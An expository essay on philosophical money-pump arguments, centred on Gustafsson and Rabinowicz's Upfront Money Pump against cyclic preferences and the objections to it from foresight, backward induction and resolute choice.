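# The Upfront Money Pump: Gustafsson's argument that cyclic preferences are irrational even with foresight

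## Cyclic preferences and why the classic money pump fails

A money pump is a series of offers, known in advance, that leads an agent to pay for something they could have kept for free. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to argue for rules about preference. If breaking a rule exposes an otherwise rational person to such a loss, they take that as a sign that following the rule is a requirement of rationality. Money pumps are best known as an argument against cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

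The usual money pump against cyclic preferences fails because a person who thinks a few steps ahead can avoid the loss. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed the Upfront Money Pump for people who think ahead. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, then used it as the first step in a longer argument for Expected Utility Theory, according to which a rational agent ranks prospects (probability distributions over final outcomes) by their probability-weighted utility.

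An agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, when they hold X at least as preferred as Y but don't hold Y at least as preferred as X. Gustafsson's opening example of a cycle is set in a dean's office in 1955, where a candidate considers three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C because, in each case, the higher rank outweighs a $500 difference in salary. But the candidate prefers C to A because the $1,000 difference outweighs the higher rank. The candidate's preferences therefore form the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

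Cycles can also come from differences too small to notice. Someone trying to cut down on sugar may prefer one lump in their coffee to two, and two to three, because they can't taste the difference, but prefer three lumps to one because they can taste that difference. Majority voting can also produce cycles. If a third of the voters rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. None of these people is obviously confused, so it takes an argument to show that cyclic preferences are irrational.

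### The standard pump

A souring of A, written A−, is a version of A that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. Here A− is the full professorship with the candidate $20 poorer. Gustafsson assumes that whenever someone strictly prefers X to Y, they also prefer some souring of X to Y, though the souring may have to be very slight. Without this assumption, a candidate could escape every pump by refusing to pay anything for what they prefer. Let $20 be small enough that A ≻ A− ≻ B. Gustafsson adds, plausibly, that someone who prefers C to A also prefers C to A−.

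The candidate starts with contract A. The dean makes up to three offers and stops at the first refusal. In a decision tree, each offer is a choice node, a point at which the agent chooses:

- Node 1: C in exchange for A.
- Node 2: B in exchange for C.
- Node 3: A− in exchange for B (the first contract back, for $20).

Each trade, considered alone, gives the candidate something they prefer. They accept all three and end up with A−, although they could have kept A by refusing at node 1. In the book, the dean collects $20 at every trade and then starts a second round, but one payment is enough for the argument.

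The money pump goes back to *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes 1955), which credits the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. In its example, a "cynical department head" repeatedly takes $25 bribes from a Mr. S., who has cyclic preferences among three jobs. The paper's main concern is that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally among the jobs, since whichever he picks, he prefers another. Later writers based the argument on the avoidable loss itself.

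A candidate who accepts all three offers is myopic, treating each as if it were the last. Planning does not help much if the candidate ignores whether they will stick to the plan. Suppose they consider every possible outcome (A, A−, B and C) and rule out only A−, because they prefer A to A− and to everything they prefer A− to. They may then plan to get B by accepting the first two trades. At node 3, when A is no longer available, they take A− after all.

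### What foresight changes

So far the dean knows what is coming and the candidate may not, which spoils the argument. If a homeowner sells cheaply because only the buyer knows that a railway station is planned nearby, the homeowner has not reasoned badly. Neither has a candidate who takes contract C without knowing that two more offers will follow. Rabinowicz concluded in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) that the agent must end up worse off by their own standards, given the information they have. The agent must therefore know at least as much as the exploiter, including the exploiter's whole plan.

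The standard money pump fails if someone with cyclic preferences knows what offers are coming. Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that someone who sees what is in store can turn the offers down, and "need not act as if he wore blinders". Backward induction makes this objection precise. Starting from the end, the person predicts what they would choose at later nodes and uses those predictions to choose at earlier ones.

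- At node 3 the candidate holds B and can have A−. They prefer A− to B, so they would accept.
- At node 2 they hold C. Accepting B would take them to node 3 and so to A−, which makes this in effect a choice between A− and C. They prefer C, so they would refuse, and the offers would end.
- At node 1 they hold A. If they accept C, they will keep it. They prefer C to A, so they accept.

The candidate makes one trade, pays nothing and leaves with the assistant professorship, which they prefer to the contract they came in with. They accept the first offer and refuse the next, whereas Schick's remark suggests someone who walks away at once. Someone who, unlike this candidate, preferred A− to C would accept at node 2. Foreseeing this at node 1, they would refuse the first offer and keep A, so they would not pay either. Rabinowicz's general explanation is that refusing the first offer secures A for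 good, so a person who correctly predicts their own choices will trade only if trading ends in something they prefer to A.

Edward McClennen had argued in 1990 that foresight defeats the pump, and Rabinowicz had agreed in 1995.

### Repeating the refused offers

In the autumn of 1997 Rabinowicz found a way around the objection by removing the guarantee that a refusal ends the offers. If the candidate refuses an offer, the dean now makes it again, and there are always three rounds. Rabinowicz's original version charges for every trade. The simpler version below keeps the single $20 payment and follows the node numbering in Gustafsson's book. The last two columns give the choice that backward induction prescribes at each node and the contract the candidate would end up with.

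| Node | How the candidate gets there | Holds | Offer | Choice | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | A | C | Accept | A− |
| 2 | Accepts at 1 | C | B | Accept | A− |
| 3 | Accepts at 1 and 2 | B | A− | Accept | A− |
| 4 | Accepts at 1, refuses at 2 | C | B | Accept | B |
| 5 | Refuses at 1 | A | C | Accept | B |
| 6 | Refuses at 1, accepts at 5 | C | B | Accept | B |
| 7 | Refuses at 1 and 5 | A | C | Accept | C |

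Nodes 3, 4, 6 and 7 are final choices, so the candidate takes the contract they prefer at each. At node 2, accepting leads to A− and refusing leads, through node 4, to B. They prefer A−, so they accept. At node 5, accepting leads to B and refusing leads to C, so they accept again. Node 1 is therefore a choice between A− and B. The candidate accepts there and at each later offer, and so pays $20 for a contract they could have kept by refusing three times.

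In this tree, the outcome depends only on the number of trades. Each trade moves the candidate one step along the same path, from A to C to B to A−. If the candidate expects to accept every later offer, refusing now would leave them one step short of where accepting would, and with cyclic preferences they always prefer the further step. Rabinowicz proved that this holds for cycles of any length and any number of rounds, provided the small payments never reverse a preference. He still doubted that the loss proves cyclic preferences irrational, since a person might have good reasons for them.

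### Trust after a mistake

Rabinowicz's pump depends on what the candidate expects to do after making a wrong choice. To compare accepting with refusing at node 1, they have to predict what they would do after each, but if the reasoning is right, only an irrational candidate would make one of those choices. The game theorist Ken Binmore objected in 1987 that backward induction requires people to keep trusting their own future rationality even at points they could reach only by choosing irrationally. A person at such a point has just seen evidence against that trust. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that the person may have become less rational, since bad choices can become a habit.

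Very little of this is needed to block the pump. Suppose, as Gustafsson does, that the candidate expects to end up with C if they accept at node 1, which would mean refusing B at both node 2 and node 4. If they refuse at node 1, they expect to choose sensibly from then on and end up with B. Node 1 is now a choice between C and B, and since they prefer B, rationality requires them to refuse. They trade at nodes 5 and 6 instead and leave with the associate professorship, having paid nothing. Only the refusal at node 4 has to be an outright mistake. A candidate who expects to make it has good reason to refuse B at node 2 as well, because accepting there would lead to A−, and they prefer C to A−.

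The candidate can consistently predict a mistake at node 4, because they would reach that node only by accepting at node 1, which would be irrational given what they expect. To exclude the mistake, a defender of the pump must insist that rational people would keep choosing well, and trust themselves to, even after an irrational choice. Gustafsson finds that implausible as a requirement of rationality.

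Gustafsson and Rabinowicz try the weaker assumption that the agent stays rational, and trusts their own rationality, at nodes they can reach by rational choices. This assumption doesn't cover other nodes. Suppose, for contradiction, that refusing at node 1 is rational. The candidate then chooses rationally at node 5. Taking C there guarantees at least C and may lead to B, while refusing leads to C at best, so they take C and then trade it for B. The proof must now show that accepting at node 1 leads to A−, which they prefer to B. But accepting at node 1 may be irrational, in which case the assumption leaves open what they do afterwards. They might end up with C, so the proof fails.

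Rabinowicz anticipated some of this in 2000, suggesting that in a short pump, someone firmly convinced of their own rationality could dismiss a lapse or two as isolated mistakes. Dougherty replied in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014) that this covers only people who are that firmly convinced. Moreover, node 7 comes after two wrong refusals in a row, which a tendency to choose badly explains better than two isolated mistakes do. Dougherty also says Rabinowicz was wrong to write that only the final node lies off the path of backward induction, but Rabinowicz was writing about the standard pump, where this is true. Node 5 is still a real difficulty for the pump with repeated offers, because a candidate who reaches it has already chosen wrongly once and has yet to make a prediction.

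### Dominance instead of backward induction

Dougherty's own pump avoids such predictions. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and starts with a pint of each. An ice-cream seller announces three trades, each of which will be offered whatever Jones does about the others. Jones can trade a pint of vanilla and a small sum for a pint of strawberry, then strawberry for chocolate, then chocolate for vanilla. Taking all three leaves Jones with the same three pints and less money. Jones can foresee this and still has reason to accept each trade, because it replaces a pint with one Jones prefers, whatever happens with the other two. Refusing only the first, for instance, would leave Jones with two pints of vanilla and no strawberry, which Jones likes less even with the money saved.

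This pump is less general, because the goods must come in interchangeable units and the preference between two flavours must stay the same however many pints Jones already has. It doesn't work on the dean's candidate, since nobody can hold a full, an associate and an assistant professorship at once and trade them one at a time. Dougherty concedes that it also fails against someone whose preferences are cyclic over single pints but stop being cyclic once they own two.

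A further condition is that no choice may influence the others. If taking the first trade would cause Jones to take the rest, and refusing it would cause Jones to refuse them all, then the first decision is between a sure loss and no loss, and Jones should refuse. Dougherty thinks it is enough to assume that Jones's preferences stay fixed and that Jones decides on those preferences alone. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reply that an earlier choice could still damage Jones's later rationality, much the same objection that arose for the pump with repeated offers.

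A better pump would have to work on an agent who knows every offer from the start and reasons backwards from the last one. It should apply to single, indivisible things such as a job, and the agent must end up paying for what they had at the start. The proof may assume rational choice only at nodes that the agent can reach without first choosing irrationally. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, keep to this last condition in a pump against people who care whether the odds of a bet are known, and they call the stronger assumption of rational choice at every node "dubious". The Upfront Money Pump exploits cyclic preferences with a tree in which no choice prescribed by backward induction leads to further choices, which Rabinowicz still believed was impossible in 2001.

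## How the Upfront Money Pump works and what it assumes

In the Upfront Money Pump, the dean asks for money first. The candidate again starts with contract A and has the same cyclic preferences. The dean announces the whole plan in advance:

- Node 1: pay $20 to keep A, with no more offers.
- Node 2, if the candidate refuses to pay: B in exchange for A.
- Node 3, if they refuse that too: C in exchange for A.

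Accepting any offer ends the series, and a candidate who refuses all three keeps A for free. The dean makes the offers in the reverse order of the standard pump, where a refusal ends the series. The table works backwards from the last offer.

| Node | Accepting gives | Refusing leads to | Preference used | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | A | C ≻ A | Accept |
| 2 | B | C, taken at node 3 | B ≻ C | Accept |
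| 1 | A− | B, taken at node 2 | A− ≻ B | Accept |

The candidate therefore pays $20 at once for a contract they could have kept by saying no three times. The reasoning is short, and Gustafsson (2024) sets it out in monosyllables in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*. In a footnote, Gustafsson complains that the point "has not quite caught on yet" and cites books from 2020 and 2022.

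The three preferences in the table determine every choice, and a fourth, A ≻ A−, makes the result a loss. The candidate need not compare A− with C, so the argument does not assume Completeness, the axiom that of any two prospects at least one is at least as preferred as the other. The candidate also never has to choose from three or more options at once, which is hard for someone with cyclic preferences.

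A candidate who doesn't look ahead avoids the Upfront Money Pump. Treating each offer as the last, they refuse to pay (they prefer A to A−), refuse B (they prefer A to B) and accept C. Exploiting such a candidate takes the standard pump, since the Upfront Money Pump works on people who use backward induction. Gustafsson (2025), in *A Universal Money Pump for the Myopic, Naive, and Minimally Sophisticated*, presents a single scheme meant to work on both groups.

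### The proof

The candidate could reach nodes 2 and 3 only by refusing an offer that, according to the table, they should accept. The pump with repeated offers failed because it required the candidate to trust their own judgement after a mistake. The Upfront Money Pump differs because it is BI-terminating, meaning that every choice backward induction prescribes ends the decision problem. The candidate knows what they get by paying, so they need predictions only about what follows a refusal, and a proof by contradiction can begin by supposing that the refusal was rational.

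Gustafsson and Rabinowicz need only the weaker assumption that the candidate chooses rationally, and trusts themselves to do so, at nodes they can reach without an irrational choice. That assumption was not enough for the pump with repeated offers. Gustafsson's version of the proof has two steps.

1. Suppose the candidate can reach all three nodes without an irrational choice. At node 3 they would take C, since they prefer C to A. At node 2 they trust themselves to do this, so they are in effect choosing between B and C. They prefer B, so refusing it is irrational. But they can reach node 3 only by refusing B, which contradicts the supposition.
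2. Suppose instead that they can reach nodes 1 and 2 without an irrational choice. By the first step, they cannot reach node 3 in the same way, so refusing B at node 2 is irrational and rationality requires them to accept it. At node 1 they trust themselves to accept it, so they are in effect choosing between A− and B. They prefer A−, so refusing to pay is irrational. But they can reach node 2 only by refusing to pay, which is again a contradiction.

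Refusing to pay at node 1 is therefore irrational, and rationality requires the candidate to pay. If paying were irrational too, the candidate would have no rational choice, but Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue that nothing in the assumptions rules out paying. The candidate may well expect to take B after refusing, in which case paying is clearly better.

Predicting a mistake doesn't help the candidate. If they expect that, after refusing to pay, they would foolishly refuse B and C as well and so keep A, then refusing to pay would be rational, because they prefer A to A−. But they could then reach node 2 without an irrational choice, and the assumption requires them to trust themselves there. Someone who knows that they dither can still escape the pump, since the assumption is false of them. But they would keep their $20 because they dither, and a defender of cyclic preferences needs an escape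 for people who choose well.

The proof also assumes Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach.

### Longer cycles and larger losses

The same design works for a cycle of any length. Suppose someone prefers X₁ to X₂, X₂ to X₃, and so on down to Xₙ, but prefers Xₙ to X₁. They start with X₁, and the exploiter first asks for a small payment to let them keep it. If they refuse, the exploiter offers X₂ in exchange for X₁, then X₃, and so on up to Xₙ. They would accept Xₙ at the last offer. At the offer before that, they would accept Xₙ₋₁, which they prefer to Xₙ. The same reasoning applies back to the first offer, where they pay because they prefer X₁ with the payment to X₂. A cycle of n options takes n offers.

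The argument therefore covers Acyclicity, the requirement that strict preferences contain no cycle of any length. Cycles of one or two options need no money pump, because the definition of strict preference already rules them out.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also describe a ruinous version, in which the price rises by a cent with each step back from the end. The last offer is C for one cent, the one before it is B for two cents, and the one before that is A for three. The pattern repeats back to the first offer, which is to keep A for $1,000,000.02. At every node the candidate compares the offer with the next one, which costs a cent less but is for an option they like less. So they accept the first offer and lose over a million dollars, although refusing all of the roughly hundred million offers would have cost them nothing.

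This version needs a much stronger assumption about preferences. Whenever the candidate prefers one option to the next in the cycle, they must still prefer it when it costs a cent more, however much both options cost. The candidate values a higher rank more than $500 a year, but they might care more about the $500 if they had to pay a million dollars. Frederic Schick pointed out in 1986 that any payment, however small, for something the agent could have kept for free is enough, so the case against cyclic preferences doesn't depend on the ruinous version.

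### From paying to irrationality

The proof establishes that a rational candidate with these preferences pays. To conclude that the preferences themselves are irrational, Gustafsson needs further premises.

*Unidimensional Continuity of Preference* is the assumption behind A−, that a strict preference survives some small cost. It looks doubtful for people who care about something that comes in indivisible units. If a person cares only about money and A is better than B by exactly one cent, no payment is small enough to leave A better than B. Gustafsson suggests charging them a small chance of losing a cent instead. The exploiter might then gain nothing, but still risks no loss.

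The pump can also work if the agent gives up something other than money. Someone who compares jobs by salary and uses title only to break ties won't give up a cent for a better title, but they may accept a slightly smaller office.

The *Principle of Unexploitability* applies to an agent who knows what decision problem they face and whose only available way of walking away from all of an exploiter's offers would leave them with X. Under the principle, if the agent prefers X to a souring of X, it is irrational for them to follow another available plan that leaves them with that souring. Gustafsson calls this the main assumption of money-pump arguments. A plan is available if the agent can follow it intentionally, forming or keeping the intention to carry it out at each node they reach.

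Jordan Howard Sobel, Teddy Seidenfeld and Lara Buchak have each pointed out that the candidate at node 1 cannot make their later self turn down C at node 3, so they cannot secure the series of refusals that would let them keep A. If A is out of reach, paying $20 to avoid ending up with B looks sensible. Gustafsson agrees that the payment seems rational given the candidate's preferences, but he objects to the preferences themselves, because they are the reason the candidate cannot secure A. A candidate who preferred A to both B and C would refuse all three offers and keep A.

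On this reply, rationality requires the candidate to pay, but the Principle of Unexploitability forbids it. Gustafsson takes this conflict as a sign that something is wrong with the preferences. A critic can avoid the conflict by restricting the principle to plans that the agent can secure from the start, so that the candidate breaks no requirement. The argument therefore depends on whether being able to follow a plan at each step is enough to make the loss avoidable.

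Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, rejects arguments that draw conclusions about rational preferences from how rational agents behave over time. Hedden (2015) compares a money-pumped person with two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Few people conclude that the players' preferences are irrational. Perhaps the candidate at node 1 and the candidate at node 3 also each choose sensibly but together produce a bad result.

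Gustafsson replies that a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the players wanting different things, while the candidate has the same preferences at every node. The candidate's later selves also know what the earlier ones chose, so they should be able to coordinate easily. This is a good answer, at least about the source of the trouble. The candidate at node 1 and the candidate at node 3 agree about every pair of contracts, and they conflict only because their shared preferences are cyclic.

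The reply is less likely to persuade someone who accepts Hedden's wider view. In *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem Like There Are?*, Doody defines this as the view that no fundamental requirement of rationality concerns how things ought to be across time. On that view, the candidate at node 1 can only take their later choices as given, and then chooses the better of the two results they can bring about.

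Others doubt more generally that a foreseeable loss proves irrationality. Samuel Fullhart argues that a theory can lead people to results that are avoidable and bad by its own standards, and still be consistent, useful as a guide and suitable as a basis for criticism. Rabinowicz compared cyclic preferences with beliefs that break the Reflection principle, according to which people's present confidence should match the confidence they expect to have later. Someone who expects a few drinks to make them overconfident about their driving has good reason to break this principle, yet a persistent bookmaker can exploit the difference between their present and later beliefs. One difference between the cases helps Gustafsson, which is that the drinker's beliefs change for a bad reason, while the candidate's preferences don't change at all.

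Gustafsson and Rabinowicz left the question open in 2020. Elga and Gustafsson make their conclusion conditional, writing "if it is irrational to be vulnerable to a money pump".

According to the *Principle of Preferential Invulnerability*, if a combination of preferences would force someone to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, that combination is irrational in every situation. On this view, whether someone is rational does not depend on luck, so two candidates with the same cyclic preferences are equally rational or irrational, even if only one of them ever meets the dean.

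This is Gustafsson's answer to Richard Pettigrew's objection that people may think they are unlikely ever to face such an exploiter. It also answers Derek Parfit's point that cyclic preferences can have good effects, because the argument makes no claim about which preferences are useful. The drawback is that the argument gives no reason to expect people with cyclic preferences to lose money in practice.

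*The possibility of the set-up.* The principle covers only possible situations, so someone must be able to face the offers. The philosopher John Broome described a man who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because it would be cowardly to stay when the mountains are the alternative. This makes staying at home instead of visiting Rome a different option from staying at home instead of mountaineering, so his preferences aren't cyclic. They would be cyclic if he also preferred mountaineering to the first of these options, staying at home when Rome is the only alternative. But nobody can offer him that choice, because offering him mountaineering gives him a second alternative to staying at home.

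Gustafsson solves this by describing the options in terms of what it is rational to care about. The man can rationally care about being a coward, but not about which trip he turned down. His cycle then includes staying at home without being a coward, and Gustafsson holds that someone could face a choice between that and mountaineering. This works only if there are limits on what a rational person can care about, which is a substantial assumption.

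A harder case comes from population ethics. Many people prefer a large population with excellent lives (A) to a much larger one with lives barely worth living (Z). They prefer Z to a third population (A+), which has the excellent lives of A plus a great many that are slightly worse than those in Z. And they prefer A+ to A, since it only adds lives worth living. The people in A+ and Z are the same. If a person could only have come into existence through the exact causal history that produced them, offers could not lead to the same extra people by different routes, and there would be no pump. Gustafsson thinks that we should treat origins and endings alike, and that nobody would accept that a person could only have died in the way they actually will.

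### Exploitation and missed gains

A forerunner of the pump appeared in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001). In terms of the contracts, the dean offers B in exchange for A, then C for B, then A plus a $20 bonus for C, and stops at the first refusal. The bonus is small enough that the candidate still prefers C to A plus the bonus.

At the last node they would keep C. At the second they would keep B, which they prefer to C, and at the first they keep A, which they prefer to B. They therefore refuse the first offer and never get the $20. Every prescribed choice ends the problem, so this tree is BI-terminating too. The Upfront Money Pump charges a fee for accepting the first offer instead of paying a bonus for accepting the last.

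In both cases, the candidate ends up with $20 less than another series of choices would have given them. But Gustafsson and Rabinowicz count only the second case as exploitation, because a candidate who misses the bonus still has what they started with and the dean has gained nothing.

John Cantwell's Three-Way Money Pump (2002) raises the same issue. Its first node leads to one of three further choices, between A− and B, between B− and C, or between C− and A. The payments are small enough that the candidate takes the first option in each pair. Whichever way they go, they pay for something that was free elsewhere in the tree. But they might start with A and leave with C−, which they prefer to A. The exploiter may have to hand over an assistant professorship to collect $20, so it is unclear whether the candidate has been exploited.

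Gustafsson rejects the view that choosing a souring of X when X was available for free is irrational whoever profits. His reason comes from an infinite series of offers. Suppose the dean adds a dollar to contract A each time the candidate accepts, without end. The candidate can stop at any time and keep the money, but if they accept every offer they must return it all and pay $20. The case assumes only that the candidate prefers more money to less. Wherever they stop, they could have had another dollar, so if missing a sure gain were irrational, the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability would make it irrational to prefer more money to less.

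Critics have used such series against money-pump arguments in general, since accepting each offer seems reasonable but accepting them all leads to a loss. Peterson (2016) argues in *Do pragmatic arguments show too much?* that people who obey the axioms of expected utility are no better off in practical terms than people who don't.

Gustafsson answers with another proof by contradiction. If rationality required the candidate to accept every offer, they would foresee this at the first node, see that accepting leads to a $20 loss, and refuse. So rationality cannot require it. To show that rationality cannot permit it either, he adds a more cautious rule, on which an option is irrational if it might rationally lead to an outcome worse than any the alternative might rationally lead to. If accepting every offer were permitted, accepting the first might lead to the loss, while refusing it guarantees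 A.

This leaves open where to stop. Suppose the dean opens by asking for $10 to call off the whole series. A candidate who expected to accept every later offer would pay, so the dean could exploit someone with ordinary preferences. Gustafsson only sketches an answer, which is to discard any reason for choosing that the candidate would no longer find convincing after acting on it. This rules out a plan to stop after a million offers, because the candidate would want to continue when they reached the millionth. They can still refuse to pay for what is already theirs, so they keep A and take none of the dean's money.

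## Can an agent escape by keeping to a plan?

The candidate facing the dean's three offers could decide at the start to refuse them all, and then do so. They would leave with the full professorship and their $20. Philosophers call this resolute choice, which means keeping to a plan even where one would choose differently had one not adopted it.

The proof rules out this escape by assuming Decision-Tree Separability, under which only the branches the agent can still reach matter. A common first objection is that this principle describes an agent without a memory. The LessWrong forum post *a confusion about preference orderings* lists a similar assumption of the argument, that past trades must not affect whether the agent now prefers to trade.

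Under separability, the candidate at node 3 can still remember refusing to pay and refusing B, and can use those memories to predict what the dean will do next. Separability only denies that the branches the candidate can no longer reach themselves affect what it is rational to do now. A colleague might have the same preferences and also hold contract A, but receive only one offer, C. If it is rational for the colleague to take C, then separability implies that it is rational for the candidate too.

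Memory would also come too late to help the agent, because in the Upfront Money Pump the payment comes first, before there are any trades to remember. In the standard pump, the payment is the last trade, so an agent who remembers giving up A can refuse to buy it back.

There are three ways to avoid paying, and each goes against one of the candidate's preferences, given what they do later.

| Ends with | Choices | Goes against | At node |
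|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refuse all three offers | C ≻ A | 3 |
| C | Refuse twice, then accept C | B ≻ C | 2 |
| B | Refuse to pay, then accept B | A− ≻ B | 1 |

The resolute candidate takes the first way. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice, which differ in how adopting the plan is supposed to get the candidate past node 3.

### Choosing against a preference

In the simplest version, the candidate at node 3 still prefers C but refuses it. Gustafsson attributes this view to the philosophers David Gauthier and Lara Buchak. He thinks the refusal is irrational, because a full description of the outcomes already includes everything the candidate cares about. If they prefer C to A all things considered, they have no remaining reason to choose A.

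Gauthier gives a reason for keeping to the plan at node 3. Doing so gets the candidate A, whereas without the plan they would have paid at node 1 and ended up with A−. They prefer A to A−, so they are better off for having made the plan. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason at node 1 but no longer is one at node 3, where the alternative to A is C.

This reply will convince people who already think that a rational choice compares only what is still available. In *Preferences*, Thoma (2024) explores a response that gives up this assumption. Option X covers option Y if the agent prefers X to Y and to everything they prefer Y to, as A covers A−. On this response, it is irrational to make a series of choices that foreseeably ends with a covered option. The candidate may therefore leave with A, B or C but not with A−, and must go against a preference at some point.

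Thoma argues that this is no stranger than what happens in a single choice. If the dean offered all three contracts at once, the candidate would prefer another contract to whichever one they picked. At node 3, however, only A and C are left, and the candidate can have the one they prefer. Thoma's rule permits A there only if it depends on contracts that are no longer on offer.

Thoma accepts this consequence and says the obstacle is Hedden's view that rationality constrains agents only at single moments. Thoma and Hedden therefore object to the pump for incompatible reasons, so a critic cannot use both objections.

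Thoma also doubts that preferences capture everything an agent cares about. People usually form a preference late in deliberation, after weighing features such as rank and salary, and they can weigh those features badly. Going against a preference would then sometimes be the right way to serve what they care about. This is a fair challenge to Gustafsson's premise, but it is a weaker defense of cyclic preferences than it may seem. If the candidate's preferences can misrepresent what they care about, the cyclic preferences may do so too.

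An example from Warren Quinn makes resoluteness look more attractive. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes it, a person wears an electric device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week they may go up one setting and receive $10,000, but they can never permanently go back down. They can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so they always prefer the next one. But setting 1,000 is excruciating, and they prefer setting 0 to it. If they follow each preference in turn, they end up in agony with $10 million.

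Picking a tolerable setting in advance and stopping there seems sensible for this person, even though one more step will look better when they reach it. But they can also stop by backward induction. They would stay at the highest setting they prefer to 1,000, because they foresee that going further would take them all the way to 1,000. Repeating this reasoning from that setting downwards gives earlier stopping points, until they stop at one they like no less than 0. The example shows that following each preference without looking ahead can be disastrous, which Gustafsson accepts.

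In a milder version, which Gustafsson traces to Rabinowicz, people keep to a plan unless they prefer to depart from it. This doesn't help the candidate, who at node 3 prefers to depart from the plan and choose C. This version matters more when someone has no preference between keeping to the plan and departing from it.

### Changing the preferences or removing the choice

McClennen suggested that adopting a plan can change what a person prefers. Once the candidate has decided to keep A, they come to prefer it to B and C as well as to A−, so they refuse all three offers without inner conflict.

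Gustafsson readily accepts this, because "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". A candidate who has to drop the cycle to keep their money has conceded that something was wrong with it. He takes the same view of experiments by Arkes and colleagues (2016), which found that people don't let themselves be pumped repeatedly. If people change their preferences to stop the losses, they have learned what the argument is meant to show.

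A critic could say that the candidate needs different preferences only in the dean's office and can go back to the old ones afterwards. Gustafsson answers with the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, under which preferences are irrational in every situation if there is any situation where they would force the agent to violate a requirement of rationality. Without that principle, changing preferences temporarily looks like a reasonable precaution.

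On another version, adopting the plan makes the candidate unable to depart from it. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. But people who decide to do something can usually still change their minds. If the candidate can bind themselves, that is a further option at node 1, which the original problem doesn't contain. Gustafsson says the same about a decision that changes the candidate's preferences.

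The pump still works with the extra option, provided the option costs enough. Suppose the candidate could bind themselves, or change their preferences, for $30. At node 1 they can pay the dean $20 and end up with A−, refuse and end up with B, or spend $30 and keep A. They would rather lose $20 than $30, and they prefer A− to B, so they pay the dean.

This defence succeeds because the argument needs only one possible situation in which the candidate cannot escape. But a person who foresees the dean's offers and can bind themselves to a plan for free loses nothing.

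### Caring about the plan

The candidate could also refuse C without going against any preference if they cared about how they got a contract. At node 3, their options would then be "A, having kept to my plan" and "C, having broken it", and they might prefer the first. Gustafsson finds this idea in work by McClennen and the economist Mark Machina. McClennen had earlier appealed to a second-order preference for being steadfast, which outweighs the ordinary preference for C without removing it. Gustafsson replies that anything strong enough to decide the choice belongs among the candidate's overall preferences, so the two versions are equivalent.

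If people could describe outcomes as finely as they liked, no pattern of choice would violate any axiom. For example, someone who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A could remove the cycle by counting A when the alternative is B as a different outcome from A when the alternative is C.

Gustafsson therefore adopts the *Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference*, which says that two outcomes are the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between getting one for sure and the other for sure. A contract signed in blue ink and the same contract signed in black would presumably be the same outcome. In Broome's example, staying at home as a coward is a different outcome from staying at home without being a coward.

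Broome's earlier rule distinguishes two outcomes only if a rational person may prefer one to the other. Gustafsson objects that two outcomes might be so different that rationality requires a preferential gap, in which neither is at least as preferred as the other. Broome's rule would then treat them as the same outcome.

Gustafsson's own principle runs into a problem if rationality requires indifference between cups of coffee that a person can't tell apart. The principle would then treat one lump of sugar as the same outcome as two, and two as the same as three, although the person can taste the difference between one and three. Gustafsson answers that the person can tell one lump from two indirectly, because one lump tastes different from three and two lumps don't taste different from three, so rationality need not require indifference between one lump and two.

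Gustafsson says a rational person cannot care about keeping to a plan, because merely having decided to do something gives no reason to do it. Even when the candidate adopted the plan, they would have preferred to choose C over A at node 3 if the plan itself were left aside.

McClennen also considered people who care about not being exploited. At the last node of the standard pump, such a person might keep B because buying A− would mean paying for something they once had for free. Gustafsson replies that the lost chance to keep A is by then a sunk cost, which no present choice can undo. Robert Nozick, among others, thought it could be rational to give sunk costs some weight.

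In the Upfront Money Pump, the candidate can avoid appealing to sunk costs because they haven't lost anything yet at node 1. They need only dislike exploitation enough to refuse to pay. Gustafsson replies that once they have refused, the dean can no longer exploit them, so they would follow their ordinary preferences and accept B at node 2. Since they foresee this at node 1, they should regard A as already lost and have no special reason to mind paying $20 to avoid B.

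This is in tension with the Principle of Unexploitability, which treats A as still available. Gustafsson can reconcile the two claims by saying that the candidate could refuse three times, but not rationally. Still, hating to pay for what one could have kept does not seem obviously irrational, and that dislike alone would stop this pump.

Machina gives an example in which the past does seem to matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and to Benjamin, but she would rather toss a coin than do either. She tosses the coin, and it lands heads, which means Abigail wins. The mother can still give the treat to either child, just as she could before the toss, but she now prefers to give it to Abigail. Machina concludes that a rational person can take into account branches of the tree that are no longer open, in this case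 the branch where the coin lands tails.

Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, which is why she wanted to toss the coin. Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it because her mother overrode the toss or never made one. Once the outcomes are described to include fairness, the mother's choice depends only on the options she still has, as separability requires.

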